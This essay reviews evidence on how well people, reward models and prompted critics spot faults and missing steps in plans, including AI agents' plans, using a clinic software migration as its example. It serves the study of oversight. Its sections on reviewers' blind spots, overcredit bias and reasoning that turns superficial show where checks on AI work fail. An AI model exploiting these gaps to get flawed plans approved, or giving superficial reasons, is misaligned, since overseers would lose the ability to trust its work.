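The last column is the total share that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". People with a shortened tree gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could see. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% among the students who had no starting, ignition or mischief branch. In a second study, people with a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. An incomplete list of risks can therefore make a plan look safer than a complete list would.

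On the same shortened tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems" and the students only 16%, though there were too few mechanics to be sure of the difference. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh. In a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust fully. So an expert reviewer is probably better than a novice at noticing gaps, but not reliably good at it.

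The effect may occur because people don't think of causes the fault tree leaves out, because they count a missing cause under a branch that is shown, or because they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They identified the failure to think of unseen causes as a broad threat to such estimates, and found that unclear boundaries between branches can add to it.

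Someone reading the clinic's four-step plan is in much the same position. Each step suggests a way it could fail: the export might stop halfway, the file might not convert, the import might crash, or a login might not work. None of them suggests that a patient might book on Saturday afternoon, which belongs under "all other problems". Ought's judges made a similar mistake when they overlooked missing evidence about films. However, the students and mechanics were estimating shares and hadn't been asked to search for gaps, so a reviewer who is told to search might do better.

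### Expert forecasts compared with results

Experts can also be too sure of what a plan will achieve. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. All seven were judging the same embankment, though, so the result is closer to one piece of evidence than to seven independent ones.

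Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran a much better test of expert foresight. They took 43 research ideas about language models that experts had already scored, and paid 43 researchers to carry them out. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. Each researcher chose some topics and got a random idea from one of them, without learning who had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

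The table shows the average scores on a ten-point scale and the correlation between an idea's scores before and after it was carried out. A correlation of 1 would mean the early scores perfectly predicted the later ones, and 0 would mean they didn't help predict them.

| Score | Written by | Before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Humans | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness | AI | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
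| Excitement | Humans | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Excitement | AI | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Novelty | Humans | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Novelty | AI | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Overall | Humans | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| Overall | AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, the AI's scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures, so an overseer with money for only some of the projects would have favoured them. After execution, the effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the AI's ideas and by 0.05 for the human ideas. The AI's ideas then scored lower on every measure, although these final differences aren't statistically significant in an analysis that treats each idea as one data point.

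The reviewers were about right on how effective the human ideas would be on average, since that average hardly changed once the ideas were carried out. But they had almost no success in predicting which of those ideas would do well, with a correlation of 0.02.

These correlations are uncertain. With 24 ideas, the 95% confidence interval around 0.17 runs from roughly −0.25 to 0.54, so the reviewers may have predicted results moderately well, but the study was too small to detect it. Reviewers also disagree with each other, which pushes correlations towards zero even when their judgements are sound. The fall in the AI ideas' scores is much stronger evidence than the correlations.

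#### What the reviewers had overlooked

Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed an idea would work when they scored it. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards, nearly all considered how well the method had performed, and many objected to missing comparisons with earlier methods, heavy computing requirements or poorly chosen measures.

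Only an experiment could have shown whether a new method would beat a simple one, but reviewers could have found some of the other faults in the proposals, such as by looking up the datasets they relied on. One AI idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist, and another used two datasets that lacked the social information it needed.

Six of the AI's ideas, and none of the humans', included human evaluation of the results. The researchers replaced it with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One of these ideas involved native speakers of several languages, and an early reviewer thought this analysis could be a major contribution. The researcher who ran the project used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. The early reviewers had given credit for a subtask that couldn't be solved with the resources available. These substitutions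 explain only a little of the gap, because without those six ideas the AI's effectiveness score still fell by 1.92 points.

The study has other limits. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and their authors had aimed for projects that would take no more than three months. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. Researchers spent an average of 94 hours carrying out an AI idea and 113 hours carrying out a human one, though reviewers rated the two groups about equally faithful to the original ideas. The model is now old, and a newer one might propose fewer datasets that don't exist.

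A research idea is also harder to judge than a plan like the clinic's. Researchers try things because they don't know whether they'll work, while many clinics have changed their software before. People can therefore probably judge routine plans better than the near-zero correlations indicate. Reviewers of routine plans still seem likely to assume that the important steps will succeed, since they have even less reason to question those steps than reviewers of research ideas do.

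### People approving an AI agent's plan

Many AI agents now show the user a plan before they change anything. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a typical arrangement where the planner can read files but has no tools for changing them. The user either approves the plan or sends it back with comments. Users can catch mistakes at this stage, but they don't always do so.

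*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task, and three plans were good while three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent while it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome.

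The next table covers the 124 people who couldn't correct the agent during the work. The most any of them could change was the wording of the plans, which about half could edit.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan (no editing) | Correct result, no editing | Correct result, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
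| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip | Good | 81% | 6% | 3% |

Without editing, people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time on average and the good ones 87% of the time. This poor result is partly due to the measure, because participants were predicting the outcome, while He and colleagues compared their answers with the quality of the plan. The credit-card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so trusting it was reasonable. The trip plan was good, but the agent then usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request.

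The currency task is the clearest case of people accepting a bad plan. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and, separately, to sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. The participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, yet 89% trusted the plan. As with the tin-and-copper question, people can see the fault only if they keep the executor's limits in mind.

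Editing fixed a few of the currency plans but lowered the average quality of all three good plans. Only two of its effects on results were statistically significant across the whole study, an improvement on the currency exchange and a decline on the alarms. This makes sense if people edit without being able to tell good plans from bad ones, since changing a plan that is already right can't improve it and may make it worse.

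Most people who could edit the plans did so, with 104 of 121 participants changing at least one. Together they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. The larger number of deletions is consistent with missing steps being harder to spot than bad ones, but the counts don't show which edits were good. One participant said they mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Editing made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and left people less confident in the plans.

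Correcting the agent during the work helped more. On the trip task, it raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan, because some of them noticed that the agent had picked the wrong itinerary. The participants were online workers who earned an extra £0.05 for each good plan or correct result and had no stake in the money or the holiday. People reviewing their own plans would probably take more care.

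#### Plans for the user's own spreadsheet

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gave participants more of a personal stake. In the study, 24 people used a spreadsheet agent for open-ended tasks such as making their own household budget. Each person did one task with a planning mode and one without. In planning mode, the agent first asked questions, then showed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps.

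Only 10 of the 24 made any change to the first plan, and 2 edited its text directly. Kumar and colleagues also counted how many requirements people gave the agent at each stage. Per task, people gave an average of 4.1 in answer to the agent's questions, 0.7 after seeing the plan and 1.3 after seeing the spreadsheet. People may have added so few after seeing the plan because the questions had already covered the main points, or because they can answer a question such as "what are your sources of income?" more easily than they can notice that a seven-sentence plan leaves the topic out.

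The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without planning. People preferred the planning mode and needed fewer turns to correct the result, but they took slightly longer overall (10.4 minutes compared with 8.8). Because the tasks had no right answers, the study can't show whether anyone approved a faulty plan. The researchers work for Microsoft, which has since added the planning mode to Excel.

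#### Plans for code

Professional programmers seem to put more work into plans. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects and analysed 102 Reddit discussions. Developers typically revised a plan several times before letting the agent start. They added constraints, prohibited actions, and lists of files the agent was allowed to change. Some asked a second AI system to criticise the plan, and one had two systems exchange criticisms until they agreed.

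Even so, developers noticed some omissions only when the code was finished. One told Park and colleagues that a plan can't capture everything they intend, and that the agent fills some gaps with guesses that become visible only when they review the result. Another said that most corrections were needed because "I didn't communicate something". These developers had written or at least shaped the plans themselves, so reading them more carefully wouldn't necessarily have helped.

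Other developers strongly praise planning. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one writes that a review by a stronger model improves their plans "surprisingly often". These are opinions, and the Reddit discussions are a biased sample because Park and colleagues picked the threads with the most discussion of supervision. *AppLooper* (2026) summarises a trial of the HULA system, in which engineers could refine an agent's coding plans. The engineers felt it saved effort on some straightforward tasks but still had concerns about the quality of the code. None of this evidence measures how many bad plans developers catch.

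*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 sets of finished code changes that agents had proposed and projects had accepted. In 79.1% of them, there was no visible exchange of feedback and no correction by a reviewer. People may still have read the code, since some of it surely needed no changes, and developers may have revised it privately before proposing it. Reviewers visibly intervened in 1 of 167 cases for OpenAI's Codex and 29 of 49 for GitHub's Copilot, which suggests that much of the difference between tools lies in where the discussion takes place.

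### Ways to find a missing step

If people rarely notice gaps when they simply read a plan, an overseer can review it in another way. Several methods might have exposed the missing booking freeze in the clinic's plan. None has strong evidence for this purpose, but they take little time compared with dealing with a failed move.

#### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, reviewers imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the exercise, wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. He credited a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. But that study counted the reasons people gave and didn't test whether they were correct. It also attributed the increase in reasons to treating the outcome as certain, rather than to looking back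 on it from the future.

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had people assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than several other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is useful when reviewers trust nearly everything, as they did in the currency task. But a method that made people equally doubtful of good and bad plans would not help them choose between them.

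At the clinic, the manager could tell the staff, "It's Monday morning and the move has failed. What happened?" Someone might describe a patient who arrives for an appointment that isn't in the system. But staff who have just read the plan may well name only failures in its visible steps, such as the import crashing or the logins not working. A better question, based on the completeness check, is, "Every step worked, and a patient's appointment is still missing. How?" Almost the only answer left is that the appointment was never in the file. The manager can ask this, though, only after identifying a lost appointment as the failure to worry about.

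#### Checklists

A checklist can help a reviewer notice what a plan leaves out. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) proposes checking that a coding plan contains the steps, the files they affect and a way to test the result. These items are based on the three most common kinds of content in the plans that developers store with their code. A plan that lacks any of them probably doesn't give the agent enough guidance.

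The clinic's plan lists the steps and the systems they affect, but it doesn't include a test of the result. If asked for one, the manager might add "on Monday, compare the appointments in the two systems". That comparison would reveal the missing booking, but only after the move. A plan could also pass this checklist with a weaker test, such as checking that the new system holds everything in the export file.

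The checklist item that would catch the fault in advance is "What could change during this step, or between this step and the next?" It applies to any plan that copies information from one place to another, so someone who had never heard of the clinic could put it on the list. A checklist of problems from earlier projects is useful only to the extent that those projects were varied. The fault-tree experiments also suggest that a reviewer who has ticked every item may think less about problems that aren't on the list, so it would be sensible to do an open search for problems before using the checklist.

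#### Lists made before seeing the plan

If the problem is that a plan directs people's attention to its own steps, they can think about the task before reading the plan. The manager could ask a receptionist, a doctor and the supplier's technician to each spend ten minutes listing what has to happen for the move to succeed, before seeing the plan or talking to each other. The manager then checks their lists for anything missing from the plan.

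The technician's list might closely match the four steps. The receptionist sees bookings come in all weekend, so the receptionist's list would naturally include "decide what to do about Saturday's bookings". Choosing people who deal with different parts of the work matters more than having many of them, because three technicians would probably all leave out the same thing.

The evidence for this method is indirect. The method follows from Russo and Kolzow's finding that people fail to think of unseen causes, and it resembles the lists of facts that helped the judges of clinical notes. Some developers in Park and colleagues' study do something similar when they have two AI systems write separate plans and then compare the plans. Independent lists also take more work to interpret than a checklist. An item may be missing from the plan because it's unnecessary, and a plan that takes a different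 approach can lack half the listed items and still be good.

#### Small trial runs

People notice things in results that they miss in plans, as the developers and the research reviewers did. A small trial can produce some results early. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers who had an agent solve a problem in steps gave it expert knowledge in 64% of their requests for code changes, compared with 47% for those who asked for everything at once. The developers chose their own way of working, so the difference may come from the people rather than the method, but it is consistent with the idea that partial results remind people of what they know.

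Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet agent has a button that runs the plan up to a chosen step. Only 6 of the 24 participants used it. Most tasks took about ten minutes, so participants could run the whole plan and fix the result without losing much time.

A trial at the clinic could be a very poor test of the plan if it's too controlled. Suppose the technician exports ten made-up appointments one evening, converts them and imports them. The trial would expose a problem with the file format, but nobody would be booking appointments at the time, so the old and new systems would match and the plan would look sound.

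A better trial would use one doctor's real appointments on a working day. The technician exports them at nine and imports them into a test copy of the new system, while the receptionist keeps using the old one. At five, they compare the two. If patients book, move or cancel that doctor's appointments three times a day on average, at random times, there is about a 95% chance that at least one change will be missing from the test copy. If they compare after one hour instead of eight, the chance is about 31%. A trial therefore has to include the conditions that could cause problems and last long enough for those problems to appear.

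## How well reward models and prompted critics judge plan steps

Independent lists and trial runs take too much staff time when an overseer has hundreds of plans to review, so AI developers often give the job to another model. One option is a process reward model, and another is a prompted critic, which is a general language model prompted to find faults but not specially trained as a scorer.

### Faults planted in breakdowns

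SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH tests both reward models and prompted critics on the unsound, incomplete and redundant breakdowns described in the first section. Li and colleagues built it from 2,995 solutions to mathematics problems, all with planted errors. In 463 of them, the error is in a step that divides the problem into subproblems or sets out a plan for solving it. The other solutions have errors in steps such as drawing a conclusion or combining earlier results.

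In one example, solving a differential equation requires using a known point to find a constant, C. The task breakdown in step 2 leaves out this subproblem, so C never gets a value and the final answer is wrong. A reward model flagged the resulting mistake in step 5 but missed the omission in step 2.

To make the test, the researchers started with solutions that reached the right answer and in which GPT-4o had found no wrong step. GPT-4o then rewrote each one to include a chosen type of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a rewritten solution only if it looked plausible and contained the intended error, and 92.7% passed. Three volunteers applied the same criteria to a random tenth of the data and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini were also among the critics tested, so their scores call for a little more caution than the others.

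The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising faulty steps:

F1 = 2h / (2h + m + f),

where h is the number of steps of that kind that the model recognises, m is the number it misses, and f is the number of other steps it mistakes for that kind. The best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was right about 90.8% of correct steps and 42.9% of faulty ones. About 34% of the steps in the test are faulty. In 1,000 steps, the model would therefore approve 599 of the 660 correct ones and flag 146 of the 340 faulty ones. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct steps and 0.53 for faulty steps, which gives an average of 0.68, or 68 out of 100. A model that approved everything would score about 40, and one that flipped a coin would score about 50.

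| Model | Type | Overall | Incomplete breakdowns | Redundant breakdowns | Unsound breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Reward model | 43.6 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Reward model | 48.8 | 46.6 | 47.3 | 42.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Reward model | 51.5 | 50.6 | 50.9 | 44.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | Reward model | 61.9 | 59.3 | 50.1 | 53.7 |
| MathShepherd-Mistral-7B | Reward model | 64.4 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 56.7 |
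| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Reward model | 68.0 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 70.8 | 69.9 | 60.0 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 73.0 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 73.5 | 67.3 | 61.4 | 68.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Critic | 73.8 | 70.0 | 67.9 | 59.8 |
| o3-mini | Critic | 75.7 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 68.0 |

Every critic scored higher overall than every reward model. Nearly all the models did worse on breakdowns than they did overall, and the best reward model did little better than chance on redundant ones. Li and colleagues think reward models are trained on too few breakdowns, because most steps in worked solutions are deductions.

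They also say that redundancy is the hardest fault to detect, because a needless step looks normal. Their figures support this for steps that combine results, where redundancy has the lowest score for 10 of the 11 models, and for steps that gather information, where it has the lowest for 8. For breakdowns, however, redundancy is lowest for only 5 models and unsoundness for another 5. The averages across all 11 models are 55.5 for redundant breakdowns, 56.6 for unsound ones and 60.1 for incomplete ones, so redundancy and unsoundness are about equally hard to detect in breakdowns.

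The redundant examples may also be unusual, because GPT-4o was instructed to write flawed solutions that lead to a wrong answer, and a needless subproblem normally wastes effort without changing the answer. Some of these solutions probably contain another mistake, so the scores may not measure how well a model detects steps that are merely redundant.

Incomplete breakdowns got the highest average even though Fox and colleagues found that machine judges are very bad at noticing omissions. This is likely because the score covers every step of the solution. Solutions with a faulty breakdown contain 3.3 faulty steps on average, so a model can gain credit by noticing later that C has no value. A plan that nobody has carried out gives fewer such clues. For example, the clinic's import step reads the same whether or not anyone has stopped new bookings. A score of 70.4 on these solutions therefore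 probably overstates how well o3-mini would find a missing step in a plan.

The task's wording may have made some faults harder to find. Critics were told to "evaluate each step independently", but a reviewer can't tell whether a step is unnecessary without looking at the others. Critics might do better if asked directly which parts the plan could do without.

Models also tend to notice errors late. Across the whole test, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini often raised their first objection some steps after the first real error. In solutions with a faulty breakdown, the first error comes at step 3 on average. MathShepherd, by contrast, often objected to correct early steps. A late objection to a finished solution is still useful, because someone can go back and correct the solution. But if a reviewer checks the clinic's plan one step at a time while staff carry it out, a late objection might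 come after staff have wiped the old system.

These errors are all synthetic, the tasks are mathematical, and the models date from early 2025 or before. There seem to be no published scores for newer models, which would probably do better. The results are most useful for showing which kinds of mistakes a reviewer might make.

### Approving faulty steps that look plausible

Models with similar average scores can make very different kinds of errors. The next table shows models' accuracy separately for correct and faulty steps in SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH and in PRMBench, another set of mathematics solutions with known errors.

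| Model | Benchmark | Right about correct steps | Right about faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH | 90.8% | 42.9% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH | 22.7% | 93.0% |
| o3-mini | SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH | 82.6% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRMBench | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | PRMBench | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | PRMBench | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | PRMBench | 52.3% | 73.9% |
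| GPT-4o | PRMBench | 82.9% | 58.2% |

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use the term "overcredit bias" for the tendency to approve plausible but wrong steps. They trace it partly to training data. In PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' set of step labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because one bad step makes a solution wrong even if it contains many good ones. Standard training treats each step separately, so a model can do well by favouring the label "correct".

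This bias also appears in prompted critics, though Skywork-PRM-7B and GenPRM-7B have the opposite one. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a language model acting as judge was less accurate on flawed solutions than on correct ones, and it got worse at recognising flawed solutions as the problems got harder. An overseer choosing an automatic reviewer should ask for separate error rates for correct and flawed work.

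#### Why wrong approvals do more damage

An overseer might ask a planner for many plans and use one that the reviewer approves. Suppose a share p of the plans are good, and the reviewer approves every good plan but also a share α of the bad ones. Agrawal and colleagues show that, as the number of plans grows, the chance of ending up with a good plan approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If 20% of the plans are good and the reviewer approves all of them along with 30% of the bad ones, the share of approved plans that are good is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.24), or about 45%. Generating more plans won't raise this share.

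A reviewer that rejects half of the good plans and all of the bad ones has a milder problem. Everything it approves is good, but it might approve nothing. If 20% of plans are good, each new plan has a 10% chance of being approved, so the overseer has about an 88% chance of finding a good one among 20 plans and about a 99% chance among 40.

The formula assumes that the reviewer only says yes or no and that the overseer picks at random from the approved plans. A reviewer that gives graded scores could do better by ranking good plans above bad ones. But with thousands of plans, the highest score may belong to a bad plan that the reviewer overrates. That risk grows if a planner trains on the reviewer's verdicts, which a later section covers. The comparison also changes when there is only one plan to review, since rejecting a good plan could then mean the work never gets done.

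To reduce wrong approvals, Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen model to score the correct step higher in pairs of next steps that follow the same beginning. They created extra wrong steps by taking a later step from the same solution, which may be true but comes too early. On PRMBench, the retrained model still approved 47.1% of faulty steps, down from 69.3%, and the share of correct steps it rejected rose from about 4% to 13%.

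Training a model to mark out-of-order steps as wrong should suit plans, where an import before the export is a serious mistake. But some steps can safely come early. The clinic could give staff their logins before the export, and a model trained this way would learn that doing so was wrong. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) instead takes its training data from planning problems.

### Checking plans when the rules are complete

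Early studies suggested that language models check plans poorly. In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4 often approved invalid plans when it checked its own work. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can help when combined with outside verifiers. *ACPBench* (2024) tested models on planning problems with fully stated rules. Eight of the small models got between 36% and 57% right on yes-or-no questions about whether a plan was valid, and between 38% and 62% right on yes-or-no questions about unneeded actions. Guessing gets 50% on both.

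Newer models do much better. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used a harder version of the same benchmark, in which models must write the answer themselves. On plan validation, where a model must name the first action that can't run, two fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-12B, each got 93.1% right. Finding unneeded actions and simplifying the plan was the easiest of the eight tasks for the models overall. GPT-5 also did well, scoring 99.6% on PlanBench in the study by Ramani and colleagues. The early results are therefore a poor guide to current models on this kind of problem, though none of these newer tests has a model check a plan it wrote itself.

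Other tasks in the benchmark remained difficult. These are the scores when the models reasoned step by step:

| Task | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first action in a plan that can't run | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Work out what an action changes | 76.2% | 77.7% |
| Name a fact that can never become true, if there is one | 56.9% | 46.9% |
| Name a fact that must become true on every route to the goal | 53.8% | 57.7% |
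| List every action that can run now | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Name an action that can never run, if there is one | 6.9% | 7.7% |

A model only has to follow one sequence of actions to validate a plan, but it has to consider every sequence to show that something can never happen. Huang and colleagues analysed the answers statistically and found that these were two separate abilities. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly affected the second.

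Checking the clinic's plan for completeness requires the second ability, because none of the four steps covers the patient who books on Saturday. A model that scores 93.1% on validation could still be poor at checking completeness.

In a further experiment, giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that could become true raised its accuracy at naming a fact that can never become true from 55.4% to 70.0%. Giving it roughly half the list lowered its accuracy to 36.9%. The students with incomplete fault trees made a similar mistake despite a warning, so telling a critic that its list of possible problems may be incomplete might not prevent this mistake.

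The model did no better when it wrote its own program to produce the list. Its accuracy on the same task was 35.4%, mainly because the programs described the problem wrongly. Across all eight tasks, the final answer was correct whenever the program's list was correct. Where a correct formal model exists, it therefore makes sense to leave the search to a planning program and have the language model read the results.

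Narrower questions can help too. Models averaged 63% accuracy when they said yes or no to a suggested answer about whether an action could ever run, and 3% when they had to find such an action themselves. The real benefit is much smaller than this difference, because guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right.

Huang and colleagues tested no proprietary models and no model larger than 27 billion parameters, so the leading systems may be much better at this kind of search. But like PlanBench, the benchmark states every precondition and effect, which ordinary plans don't.

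### Comparing finished runs by agents

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, test how well models judge complete records of an agent's work, including what each tool returned. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair respond to the same user with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one. Planning accounts for 484 pairs, and the others cover refusing harmful requests, recovering from errors and recognising that no tool can help.

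About 70% of the runs are unedited attempts by agents. The researchers added faults to the rest, such as a dropped constraint or a wrong budget figure. Language models scored each run from 1 to 5, and these scores determined which run in a pair counted as better. The scoring rules for planning penalize omissions more than waste. A run with one or two repeated tool calls can still get a 4, while one with missing subtasks gets a 2.

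Two people also chose the better run in 80 of the planning pairs. Their agreement was the lowest of the four categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This kappa measures the two people's agreement with each other, so it only indirectly supports the models' labels.

The table gives the accuracy of four prompted judges and one reward model. Guessing would get 50%. The last column also includes the three categories that aren't about planning.

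| Judge | Single-turn, easy | Single-turn, hard | Multi-turn, easy | Multi-turn, hard | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 84.6% | 74.7% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 79.5% | 74.8% | 69.3% | 61.6% | 69.6% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 79.9% | 74.1% | 70.3% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 62.2% | 64.0% | 45.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 76.6% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 60.2% | 67.4% |

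No judge reached 71% on the whole benchmark. GPT-5 did well on easy single-turn planning but fell to 45.8% on the hard multi-turn pairs. There are only 73 of these pairs, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 57%, and GPT-5 may have done no worse than guessing. The small Qwen3-4B-Instruct beat GPT-5 on three of the four planning categories, so an overseer can't assume that a generally more capable model will judge plans better.

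Wang and colleagues describe several mistakes that judges make repeatedly. When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often preferred the run that completed the original plan. If the clinic's manager decided on Friday that one doctor's appointments should stay in the old system, such a judge might still favour an agent that moved everything. Judges also favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over ones that answered directly. And they often gave credit for retrying after an error even when the agent only repeated the failed call.

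Accuracy also dropped sharply on long records, once the input passed 32,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), and several judges then did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most for prompted judges, probably because they read both runs at once, while the reward models scored each run separately.

Even an unreliable judge can be useful for choosing among several attempts. In a separate benchmark of tool use, an agent made four attempts at each task. Picking an attempt at random gave a score of 49.3, letting Qwen-Plus choose gave 55.1, and always picking a successful attempt when there was one would have given 61.5. Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible improvement. The weakest judge, Llama-3.2-8B, was barely better than random.

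These results probably overstate how well the same models would judge plans in advance, when there are no tool responses to read. Ghafouri's judges did much worse without them.

### Predicting which research idea will work

Research ideas offer a more direct test of foresight, because a program can compare predictions about them with results published later. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers. A model read descriptions of two methods with the results removed and predicted which would perform better on most of the chosen benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea was published after the main model's training cutoff.

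Models often change their answer when two options swap places, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under this rule, answering at random each time would score 25% on average, while picking one idea at random and sticking to it would score 50%. The paper describes untrained models as no better than random guessing, with GPT-4.1 scoring 51.9% even with summaries of related papers. But a model that was sometimes inconsistent could score 50% and still have some ability to pick the better idea.

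After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 got 77.0% right. When it was trained on its own explanations as well as the outcomes, it got 48.0% right. Wen and colleagues suspect that the explanations were often unsound, because the model was so inaccurate when it wrote them. On 600 pairs, giving the untrained model summaries of whole papers as background reading raised its accuracy from 42.0% to 53.0%, but giving it only abstracts lowered its accuracy to 38.8%.

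The researchers then compared the trained system with 25 human experts on 45 pairs about language models. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the human score to 27 (60.0%), though picking those experts required knowing the answers. The comparison is too small to show how far ahead the system is, but it fits the earlier evidence that experts are poor at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

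In a small test on unpublished work, whose results the model could not have already seen, the system predicted whether each of 33 ideas would beat an existing method. The ideas came from the same line of research as Si and colleagues' study. The system was right about 21 of them, or 63.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 78%. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the existing method won. If it won most of the time, always predicting that the new idea would lose might have been just as accurate.

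Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead the system much. The researchers also had a language model suggest features that might sway the system, such as complicated mathematics, and tested 289 of them. Average accuracy was 81.3% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it didn't, so these features affected the predictions but couldn't explain most of the system's success.

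#### Smaller models and other fields

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with only eight billion parameters on a similar task. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, mostly for language tasks, and used the same strict rule about swapped answers. The trained model got 77.1% of the test pairs right, while GPT-5, without special training, got 61.1%. The trained model was least accurate when the two ideas had performed similarly.

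The advantage disappeared in other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the trained model got 45.7% and GPT-5 got 46.0%. Both are well above the 25% that coin flips would get, but neither would be reliable enough to guide research spending. These pairs also included very close results, which are harder to judge. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so newer models may do better.

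Another version of the trained model, which wrote reasons before answering, did best on the other fields (49.1%) and also got 67.5% on a set of pairs from Wen and colleagues. But its reasons had often become superficial, which an overseer who read only the verdicts would miss. It would write, for example, that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

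Nearly all of the trained versions also favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. This preference can help on a leaderboard, where later methods often beat earlier ones, but it wouldn't help the clinic's manager choose between moving all the appointments at once and moving one doctor's at a time if the same planner had written both plans that afternoon.

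## Getting labels to train an automatic plan reviewer

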